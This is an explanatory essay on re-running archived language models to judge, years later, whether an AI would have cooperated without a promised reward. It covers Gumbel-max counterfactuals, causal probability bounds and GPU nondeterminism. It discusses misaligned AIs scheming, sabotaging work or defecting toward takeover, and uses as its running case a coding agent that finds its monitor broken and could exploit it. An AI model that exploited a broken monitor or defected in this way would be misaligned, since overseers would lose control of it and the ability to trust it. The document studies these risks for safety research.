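# Re-running an archived language model to find out what it would have done

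## Why would anyone re-run an archived model?

A large language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes. A developer can store a copy of the weights, retire the model, and load it again years later. This possibility interests AI safety researchers because of a proposal to reward AI systems for cooperating with humans. Some systems may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and such systems might help take control away from humans. Under the proposal, humans promise to reward these systems if they cooperate instead, and give the rewards later, when people are better able to find out which systems cooperated. One way to find out would be to run the old model again and see what it does.

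### The compensation proposal

In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Tom Davidson (2023) argues that a misaligned AI will help a takeover only if it judges that this serves its interests better than cooperating with humans. He therefore proposes that developers make cooperation worth more by committing to compensate AIs that cooperated when defecting would have helped a takeover. Payment would come after "the singularity", by which he means a time when people have fully solved AI alignment and become very rich. By then, he writes, it will be "extremely cheap" to verify that an AI cooperated and to pay it generously. Davidson wrote the document to provoke disagreement, and he guesses that such commitments matter perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less than alignment research.

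Davidson argues that developers can train an AI to cooperate only where they can detect its behavior, because training works by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest. If an AI can defect without anyone noticing until it is too late, training can't correct it. A promise of later payment doesn't require catching defection in time, as long as someone can eventually recognize cooperation.

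Davidson asks in a footnote how anyone could detect cooperation if nobody can detect defection. He answers that some cooperation is open by its nature, as when an AI admits that it is misaligned, and that people may be able to detect the rest afterwards with much more advanced tools. His proposal depends heavily on those tools, because he wants to pay even AIs that merely behaved well when nobody would have caught them behaving badly, and that kind of good behavior looks like ordinary work.

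The quality of the check also matters to the AI's decision. Let C be the value that the AI places on compensation and T the value it places on a takeover. Let p be the probability that humans stay in control even if it defects, and d the probability that its own defection would tip the outcome. Leaving aside rival offers from other AIs, Davidson derives that the AI has reason to cooperate if

C × p > (T − C) × d.

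Suppose that C is 10, T is 100, p is 0.5 and d is 0.01. The left side is 5 and the right side 0.9, so cooperation wins easily. But the inequality holds only for a perfect check, one that pays every cooperator and no defector. If later judges pay a cooperator with probability q, and pay a defector by mistake with probability r, the condition becomes

(q − r) × C × p > (T − qC) × d.

With q at 0.9 and r at 0.1, the left side falls to 4 and the AI still does better by cooperating. With q at 0.6 and r at 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.94, so the same promise no longer gives the AI enough reason to cooperate. Whether the promise works depends on how well the judges can tell the two apart, and a more generous promise does not help if they cannot.

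Other writers have since developed the idea. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which credits the 2023 document to Davidson, argues for training AIs to prefer modest, likely payments to long shots. In one example, an AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that humans would honor their offer. A promise worth about $394 today, or roughly ten cents a day, is enough to make it cooperate. People still disagree about whether current AIs want anything stably enough for such bargains.

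### Ways of checking

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris describe the later review in more detail in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), where a "schemer" is, roughly, an AI that works strategically toward goals it hides. Most of the payment would stay in escrow until civilization is stable enough to judge the AI's conduct. By then, they expect investigators to have more capable AI assistants that they can trust, and better interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a model. They think these would let investigators determine whether the early AI ever sabotaged its work, held back useful ideas or attacked the company. They add that this requires someone to have kept the appropriate records, including the weights, important conversations and the sequences of actions the AI took.

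Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), likewise suggests making payment depend on facts that only later technology can assess, and warns that a company that has not saved a model's weights may lack the information to repay the AI. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* argues more simply that archiving is worthwhile because storage is cheap and people will have plenty of time later to work out how much an AI gave up to cooperate, which nobody can do today. Some models are already being stored, since Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its released models, as *Proof of retention* recounts.

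An archive of this kind could support at least three sorts of evidence, and logs are the natural place to start. They show what the AI did, though the record may be incomplete. For open acts of help, such as a confession that investigators can confirm, logs may be enough, but they do not show what the AI would have done under other conditions.

Directly inspecting an archived model's weights might show whether it had cooperated in good faith. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, suggests that developers commit to saving copies of AI systems and later applying tools that reveal the systems' motivations. He wants to learn what reward an AI would have wanted, but the same tools would bear on whether it had cooperated in good faith. They do not yet exist in the form he needs. Many current interpretability methods read the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it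 processes a particular text, so an investigator who used them would still have to supply the text.

The remaining option is to run the weights again. This is appealing because it resembles an experiment. Researchers can put the model back in the situation, change one thing, and observe what it does. It also depends less on future scientific progress than a theory of machine motives does.

Davidson suggests re-runs for another purpose. After the singularity, an AI would be simulated many times at the point where it chooses whether to defect, and it would be told in advance that this will happen. The AI would then have to consider that it might be in one of the simulations, where its choice cannot bring about a takeover and cooperation earns a reward. He adds that an AI might instead reason that if it defects in the original situation, it is bound to defect in the simulations too, and so will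 never collect the reward. This second argument assumes that the copies choose as the original did. A judge who treats a re-run as evidence about the past relies on a similar assumption, but because of how language models produce text, nobody can take it for granted.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Before producing each token, it reads its context, which is all the text and other input available to it at that moment. The context usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the business operating the model. The user's messages and the model's own previous output come after that.

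From the context and the weights, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …],

where T now stands for a setting called the temperature. Because every logit appears in the denominator, the probability of each token depends on the scores of all the others, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

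*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the context is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Halving the temperature sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, while doubling it to 2 flattens the distribution and lowers that probability to about 0.50.

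The software must still pick a token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the one with the highest score, here "cat". Engineers also call this temperature zero, because lowering the temperature toward zero moves all the probability onto the top token. Under sampling, the software uses a random number to pick a token in proportion to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks something other than "cat" about one time in three. The chosen token is added to the context, and the calculation is repeated for the next token, so a different choice early on changes the input to every later step.

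An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or run a command. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A coding agent may go around this loop hundreds of times in one task. By the end, much of its context is material that neither its developer nor its user wrote, such as file contents, error messages and the output of other programs.

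### The broken monitor

Suppose that in 2026 a company has a coding agent maintaining its software. The agent's context includes a promise that people will one day reward it if it cooperates with human oversight when it could have done otherwise. Partway through a routine task, the agent finds that the software monitoring it is broken and that no human has noticed. It could exploit the fault, or ignore it and finish the task, but it reports the fault. Decades later, a judge whose job is to honor such promises has the agent's weights and part of the record, and asks whether the agent would have reported the fault without the promise.

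Someone deciding how much to pay an AI may need to know what it would have done without the offer of payment. One principle Davidson considers is to pay an AI in proportion to how much it lowered the risk of catastrophe, compared with what would have happened if it had ignored the offer and followed its own incentives. Other baselines are possible, but with this one the judge cannot set the payment from the AI's report of a fault alone, because the AI might have made the same useful report without the offer.

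It is easy to misjudge why a model behaved as it did without re-running it under different conditions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving its developers about them. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, published in Transformer, reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated the money. Yet the money changed the model's behavior no more than an offer to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Someone who had seen only the runs with money on offer might well have concluded that the money was why the model took the deal. Greenblatt and Fish could avoid that mistake because they had access to the model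 and could vary the offer.

The judge would like to do the same by loading the weights, restoring the context, taking out the promise and running the agent again. But even with the promise left in, the re-run may differ from what the agent did in 2026.

One reason to re-run an archived model is that its output can change from one run to the next because of rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the last digits of a result can vary with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal logits, they can change which one is chosen, even under greedy decoding.

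Random sampling adds much more variation. If the agent ran at a temperature above zero, its report was one of several it could have produced. Given exactly the same context, it might have reported the fault in nine runs out of ten, or in only one. The record shows a single run, and the random numbers used in it are probably lost.

The judge also lacks context. The surviving record might include the agent's report but not the files it had read beforehand, the exact wording of the system prompt, or notes it had saved from earlier sessions. It might not show what else was happening on the company's machines. The judge could not recover any of this from the weights alone and would have to guess, and the agent's decision to report may have depended on a detail that the judge guesses wrongly.

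## What does "what the model would have done" mean?

The judge in the broken-monitor case asks whether the agent would have reported the fault without the promise. That sounds like one question, but people who ask what a model "would have done" may mean any of four things:

- Which tokens did the agent produce on that day?
- How likely was the agent to report the fault in that situation, and how likely would it have been to do so without the promise?
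- Would this particular run, with the same luck in its sampling, have produced the same tokens if the promise had been missing?
- Would this particular run still have reported the fault, in whatever words?

The judge can answer the question about tokens from a complete log. The question about likelihood concerns a propensity, the probability that a model takes a given kind of action in a given situation, and the judge can estimate it by running the agent many times. The questions about this particular run are harder because they concern a single past event and a version of it that never happened. The judge can't answer them with fresh runs alone, no matter how many.

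### Intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies these levels to language models. Association is about patterns in data, such as whether agents with a promise in their context report more faults. Intervention means changing something and observing the result, for instance by deleting the promise and running the agent again. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular past case, such as what an agent that had the promise and reported the fault would have done without the promise.

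An intervention is easy to confuse with a counterfactual because the judge takes the promise away in both. With an intervention, the judge learns only what to expect from an agent in that situation, while a counterfactual must also take into account that this agent did report. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach in care. A clinical trial can establish how many patients a treatment saves on average, but not whether the patient in this lawsuit was one of them.

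Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular case of disease. As *Causes of Effects* (2021) explains, they want the probability that the disease would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. In the broken-monitor case, the promise corresponds to the exposure and the report to the disease.

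Researchers calculate such a probability with a structural causal model, which treats each outcome as a function of its known causes and of leftover chance, called noise. Together, the causes and the noise determine the outcome exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, the researcher uses what happened to infer what the noise could have been, changes the cause of interest, and recomputes the outcome with that same noise. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the researcher skips the inference and uses new noise.

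For a language model, the known causes are the weights and the context, and the noise is the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so, leaving rounding aside, the judge could delete the promise and run the agent once to answer both the interventional and the counterfactual question. At any temperature above zero, the judge needs a model of how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

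### The Gumbel-max model

Researchers who study counterfactuals in language models mostly use the Gumbel-max model. In this model, the software draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax over v of (z_v + g_v).

Here z_v is the logit of token v, g_v is its noise, and "argmax over v" means the token with the largest total. At temperatures other than 1, the software first divides the logits by the temperature. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Each draw is computed as −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the sampler chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability, so nobody could distinguish a Gumbel-max sampler from any other correct sampler by counting its outputs.

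In the earlier example, "The dog chased", the logits were 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Suppose the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.81, 2.50 and 0.47, so the model writes "ball", although "cat" had the highest logit. Now suppose a different context had raised the logit of "cat" to 2.5. A fresh run, with new noise, would write "cat" about 76% of the time. With the original noise, the model would still have written "ball", because the total for "cat" would have been only 2.31. If the logit of "cat" had risen to 3.0, its total would have been 2.81 and the model would have written "cat".

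The simplest way to reuse the noise is to store it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at every step and restores it when regenerating the text from an altered beginning. Restarting from the same random seed isn't enough, because regeneration begins partway through the text and each position would get different random numbers than in the original run.

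In one example, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything she loves. They changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the old noise, it followed the original for longer but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. They then tested two models on 2,000 questions, replacing a single word or word fragment in each answer. On average, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they kept the old noise.

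The Maeve story should worry the judge, because deleting the promise also changes the wording of the context. A change of wording can alter what follows even when it doesn't affect the plot. So if the run no longer ends in a report, the judge can't yet conclude that the agent was responding to the reward. The judge could check by deleting an irrelevant sentence instead and seeing whether the report also disappears.

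If nobody stored the noise, the judge can still infer what it might have been. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a method they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The recorded token must have had the highest total, so the method draws a plausible value for that total and then draws lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the logits from these totals leaves the noise. In the example, if the recorded token is "ball", one possible draw gives "ball" a total of 2.50 and gives "cat" and "car" lower totals. The method repeats this for every position in the recorded text. After that, it uses new noise because there are no recorded tokens to infer the noise from.

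Many different sets of noise could have produced the same text, and the method returns one of them at random. The judge would therefore run the method many times and get a range of possible counterfactual texts. To do this, the judge needs the weights, the full context and the recorded output.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to see what else changes when researchers edit a model. They edited GPT2-XL, a small older model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and regenerated them with the edited model, using the inferred noise. About 55% of the regenerated sentences mentioned Rome and 45% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, including the museum's founding date in one sentence.

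Hindsight sampling can find noise for almost any text, including text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply it to essays by school and university students. They infer noise that would have led a language model to write a student's essay, then reuse it when asking the model for a better version, so that the result stays close to the original. They also multiply the noise by an adjustable factor, and a larger factor keeps more of the student's work. Because the method works even on human writing, recovering noise from a log is no evidence that the agent's software used that noise, or that it used a Gumbel-max sampler at all.

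### Why the probabilities do not settle the answer

Two samplers can give every token the same probability in every context and still imply different answers about what a particular run would have done. Oberst and Sontag show this with a sampler that lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, then draws one random number and picks the option at that point.

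Suppose options A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the sampler picked B. If it lays out the options in alphabetical order on a line from 0 to 1, its random number must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.50. Now suppose the probabilities change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. B now covers 0 to 0.25 and C covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the same random number is certain to give C. But if the sampler had used the order A, B, D, C, D would now cover 0.25 to 0.75, and the same number would be certain to give D. You couldn't tell from any amount of output data which order the sampler used.

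The switch to C is also odd because C became less likely while B stayed as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which a run may switch from one option to another only if the second became more likely relative to the first. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a run that picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler would have picked A again. Gumbel-max samplers always meet this condition.

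Some other samplers do too, but they can give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend Gumbel-max by pointing to a 1927 theory of human choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In his theory, each option has a fixed strength, chance adds an independent disturbance to each, and the strongest option wins. If there are more than two options and softmax gives their probabilities, the disturbances have to follow the Gumbel distribution. This is a good reason to study Gumbel-max first, and they describe it as largely an appeal to precedent. The judge can't use it to establish what the software on a company's server did in 2026.

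The judge is better off than a court that has to decide about a patient. Nobody knows exactly how a drug works in one body, but engineers wrote the sampler, and an archive could include its code and random state. The judge could then use the real mechanism instead of assuming one. Even so, what counts as "the same luck" would still be partly a convention. Chatzi and colleagues, for example, attach noise to positions in the output. If the agent wrote an extra sentence in the re-run before deciding whether to report, it would make that decision with noise that the original run used for some other word.

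### The broken monitor in numbers

Suppose the judge has learned from many re-runs that the agent's propensity to report the fault is 0.7 with the promise in its context and 0.4 without it. In the original run, the agent had the promise and reported the fault. What is the chance that it would have reported the fault in that same run without the promise?

Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of noise. Of these, 70 lead to a report with the promise and 40 lead to one without it. The answer depends on how many sets are in both groups. At most 40 can be, because the smaller group has only 40, and at least 10 must be, because 70 and 40 add up to 110 and there are only 100 sets. The agent did report, so the judge considers only the 70 sets that lead to a report with the promise. The chance that the agent would have reported without the promise is therefore between 10/70 (1/7) and 40/70 (4/7).

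| How the sampler uses its noise | Reports either way | Reports only with the promise | Reports only without it | Never reports | Chance that this run would have reported anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 4/7 (about 0.57) |
| Independent noise | 28 | 42 | 12 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 1/7 (about 0.14) |

Gumbel-max gives the highest figure. Suppose the agent chooses between two tokens, "report" and "ignore". It picks the token with the higher sum of logit and noise, so it reports when the noise of "ignore" minus the noise of "report" is less than the logit of "report" minus the logit of "ignore". That logit gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, with the promise and log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, without it. Any noise difference below −0.41 is also below 0.85, so every run that reports without the promise also reports with it. The overlap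 is therefore the full 40, and the figure is 40/70, or 4/7. A judge who had the stored noise would not need a probability, because they could check whether the noise difference was below −0.41.

If the noise is independent, the run without the promise is unrelated to the run that took place. The overlap is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the judge's answer is again 0.28/0.7 = 0.4. The judge would get the same figure by deleting the promise and running the agent afresh. Anyone who gives 0.4 as the answer for this particular run has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the report is no evidence of how the run would otherwise have gone.

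An ordinary-looking sampler could produce the lowest figure. Suppose the software lays the tokens along the line from most to least likely and draws one number. With the promise, "report" comes first and covers 0 to 0.7. Without it, "ignore" comes first and covers 0 to 0.6, and "report" covers 0.6 to 1. Only numbers between 0.6 and 0.7 lead to a report in both cases, so the figure is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7.

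The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) considers two models that choose between a good token and a bad one, where one model is more likely to choose the good token. The weaker model never beats the stronger one if they share Gumbel noise, but sometimes does if their noise is independent. If they choose the good token with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of the comparisons with independent noise. This matches the 12 runs in the table in which the model reports only without the promise.

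More re-runs would make the judge surer of the 0.7 and the 0.4, but they would not narrow the range between 1/7 and 4/7. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that frequencies alone can only bound such probabilities. The bounds may shrink to a single value under further assumptions, such as monotonicity, which here means that the promise never stops the model from reporting in a run where it otherwise would have. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about a patient who sues a drug's manufacturer over side effects. Even the best possible data on the drug's effects can only place the chance that it caused this patient's injury within an interval.

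Where the answer falls in this interval can decide a legal case. The chance that the promise made the difference is one minus the chance that the run would have reported anyway, so it lies between 43% and 86%. Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. By that standard, the promise caused the report if the noise was independent (60%) but not if the sampler was Gumbel-max (43%). The choice of sampler matters less when the probabilities of reporting with and without the promise are both close to 1. If they are 0.99 and 0.98, the chance that this run would have reported anyway is between 98% and 99% for any sampler. When both are close to 0, the sampler can matter a lot. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, the chance that the run would have reported anyway could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

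A real report takes many tokens, which weakens the case for 4/7. Gumbel-max guarantees stability for a single token choice compared across two given contexts. If deleting the promise changes an early word, the agent makes its later choices in different contexts, and a run that would have reported without the promise might fail to report with it. The limits of 1/7 and 4/7 still hold for the action as a whole, but reusing token noise could put the answer anywhere between them.

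### The same words or the same act

Keeping the noise fixed tends to preserve tokens, but the judge cares about what the agent did. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that a token can mean one thing in the original context and the opposite in the altered one. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The agent chooses 2. In the altered game, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the token noise makes "2" more likely because the agent produced that token the first time, so an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to face the lion.

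The opposite mistake is also possible. Without the promise, the coding agent might have opened a support ticket instead of sending a message. Few of the tokens would match, but a judge would count both as reporting the fault.

Pona and colleagues therefore add a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. They infer noise for the meaning, rather than for the tokens, from what the agent did, and use it to find the likely meaning of the agent's action in the altered situation. They then turn that meaning back into an action by weighting each available action by the model's probability of taking it and by how well it fits the meaning. Suppose that in the jungle the model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that only option 2 is courageous. If the counterfactual agent is cautious, option 2 drops out and options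 1 and 3 rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The method needs only samples from the model, so it would work without access to the logits.

They also prove that their counterfactual probabilities, averaged over all the noise that might have occurred, equal the probabilities from simply making the change and running the model. Any sound method should pass this consistency test, but passing it does not show that a method has the right mechanism. All three rows of the table pass. With Gumbel-max, 70% of runs report with the promise, and 4/7 of those would have reported without it. None of the other 30% would have, so the total is 40%. With the smallest overlap, 1/7 of the 70% and all of the other 30% would have reported without it, which is again 40%.

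Pona and colleagues compared their method with token-level counterfactuals on small models. In one test, they altered GPT2-XL so that it wrote biographies the way it usually writes about women, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same in 250 biographies. The profession changed in 40% of cases when they reused token noise, and in 4% when they used their own method with profession as the meaning. In another test, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments. The main emotion of GPT2-XL's continuation changed in 32% of cases with token noise and in 2% with their method. The gap was smaller when a second language model had to work out the categories of meaning itself, at 54% with token noise and 27% with their method. They also tried text games in which the agent picks from numbered options, but they give only individual examples. In one, the agent tended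 to pick the same option number as before under the token method, and under theirs it tended to pick options that, like the original choice, led to physical harm.

These results show that the method keeps meanings stable, as Pona and colleagues designed it to do. They don't show that it finds what a model would really have done, since nobody knows the true answer for those biographies and comments. A judge would also have to choose the categories. A judge who also cared about how promptly or fully the agent reported would need finer categories than "reported" and "did not report", and might reach a different verdict. Using meanings doesn't solve the problem of the overlap either. Even with only those two categories, the judge still has 0.7 and 0.4, and must assume something about which runs would have reported both ways.

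### Chance outside the model

An agent's run also depends on chance events unrelated to its tokens, such as a network delay that makes a test fail. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extend the Gumbel-max approach to cover such events in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*. In their study, an operator tells a Llama 3 8B agent in plain language how to set up a mobile phone base station. The agent configures it, receives measurements of speed and delay, and writes a summary. They ask what the summary would have been if the operator had asked for something else.

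Farzaneh and colleagues know the agent's own noise, because the agent's software generated it, but they have to use a simulator to infer the network's noise from the measurements. They then run everything again with the new instruction and the same noise. In 100 test cases, they asked GPT-4 which of three summaries came closest to the true counterfactual. It chose the one produced by their method in 92 cases, the one from a fresh run on the actual network in 8, and the one from a fresh run in the simulator in none.

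They could check this only because the "actual" network was a detailed simulation, which they could run again with the same random seed. They also defined the true counterfactual as that same-seed run, a definition that favors methods that reuse noise. A judge can't rerun a company's offices and computers from a seed, so they would have to rely on a model of them.

A poor model of the surroundings can make a counterfactual confidently wrong. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the software that learned how to treat them. In about 10% of the cases, their counterfactual analysis showed that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new treatment policy, although that policy was worse than the original doctors' policy. For one of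 these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the software predicted a quick recovery because it had no glucose readings. A judge missing a file the agent had read could make the same kind of mistake.

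## Why can the same weights and the same prompt give different text?

Even with the same weights and context, rounding makes the logits differ slightly from run to run, depending on the hardware and on how busy the server is. In a long answer, one of these small differences often changes a word, and the text after that word changes too. The judge has so far assumed that the weights and the context fix the logits, so that only the sampler's random numbers can change the text.

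### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but a computer that keeps only three digits stores 1250.

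Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose the same computer adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives the same result, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Language models often run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has 7 bits for the fraction. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in this format. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, which has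 23 bits for the fraction, both orders give the same total, but the order still affects the last digit when the numbers are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has 10 bits for the fraction, so its precision is between that of BF16 and FP32.

A model with billions of weights does billions of these additions for every token.

### What changes the order

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with a hundred or more cores that work at the same time. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single operation on a GPU. When a kernel adds thousands of numbers, it can give the whole sum to one core, or split it among several cores and then add their partial totals. These two methods add the numbers in different orders.

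Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the timing of parallel work, because the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines disputes this. Some kernels do add partial totals as they arrive, but the software that generates text rarely uses them, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication normally gets exactly the same result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels that add partial totals as they arrive with kernels that add them in a fixed order. The first kind gave 50 different results in 50 runs in 15 of 18 cases, while the second gave the same result in all 50 runs in every case. So timing matters for some kernels, but more often a kernel adds in a different order because its workload or hardware is different.

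The workload changes constantly because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits sums across cores. The order of addition thus depends on how many other people are using the server. Cooper and colleagues checked this with NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication. At 11 of the 12 batch sizes they tried, the numbers for one request differed from those computed when it was processed alone. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same effect in other parts of the calculation, including attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens.

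The type of GPU matters because chips have different numbers of cores. Cooper and colleagues found that a common rule for maximizing speed would split the same sum into 2 pieces on NVIDIA's A100, 8 on its L40S and 16 on its H100. Different chips also round intermediate results differently, as *IsoMoE* (2026) notes, so their results can differ even when they add the numbers in the same order.

The number of GPUs can also change the output. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers often have several GPUs each compute part of the same sum and then combine the results. Four GPUs group the numbers differently from two, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists this as one cause of changed output.

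The sums in attention get longer as the context grows, so kernels often split them. With 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel might split the sum into four groups of 250, or into a different number if more cores are free.

Servers also save intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a system prompt that many requests share. This changes the grouping. In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are already saved and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the saved tokens and two for the new ones, but only four blocks if it processes all 128 tokens together.

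The judge could easily run into this problem. The coding agent's context grew piece by piece as it read files and received error messages. If the judge processes the finished transcript in one pass, the sums may be grouped differently, even on the original GPU. The choice of attention software can also matter. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only that software within one serving program, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts.

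### Other users' requests

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, most of these effects depend on the amount of text the server processes together, not its content. If another user's question about cooking were replaced by an equally long one about chemistry, the judge's agent would normally get the same logits.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, point out that tokens from different requests then compete for places, so a request's result can depend on the other requests in its batch.

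*Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes one such limit, the average number of tokens per expert multiplied by a chosen factor. If the average is 10 and the factor is 1.5, each expert takes at most 15 tokens. If 18 tokens in the batch are sent to the same expert, the expert leaves out three. One of the three could be the coding agent's, left out only because other users happened to ask about similar things. Leaving out a token changes the calculation itself, so higher precision would not prevent the difference. The judge would need the other users' requests to reproduce it.

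Many systems have no such limit, and a limit has no effect on experts that stay below it. Even without a limit, other users' text could affect the rounding. *RaMP* (2026) shows that the fastest kernel settings depend on how a batch's tokens are spread among the experts. If the server adjusts its kernels to that spread, the order of addition may change too. Rounding can also change which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores.

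### From a near-tie to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, rounding changes the text only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model answered the same question twice and the two answers were identical up to a certain word. These were the probabilities at that point:

| Next token | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
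| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have". The logit for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first answer and very slightly lower in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could have changed the word.

After that word, the two runs have different contexts, which can change the logits much more than rounding did. One answer might begin by recalling a formula and the other by listing the information in the question. The runs may still reach the same result, and Yuan and colleagues note that replacing "the" with "that" may change nothing important. But the runs can also reason differently and end with different answers.

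In the broken-monitor case, a different word early in the agent's reasoning could change which file it opens next. That file's contents would then enter its context, and the agent might never come across the fault.

### Sampling with a fixed seed

A fixed random seed makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, but the text can still differ if the token probabilities change. For example, a sampler might lay the tokens along a line, with "know" first and "have" next. "Know" covers 0 to 0.4975 in the first answer but only 0 to 0.4664 in the second, so a random number of 0.48 would give "know" in the first and "have" in the second.

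The chance of drawing a number in that gap is about 3%. Greedy decoding is certain to change the word in this example, but in general it is at risk only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Sampling carries a small risk wherever several tokens have a reasonable chance of being chosen. So does a Gumbel-max sampler, which changes its choice when rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal sums of logit and noise.

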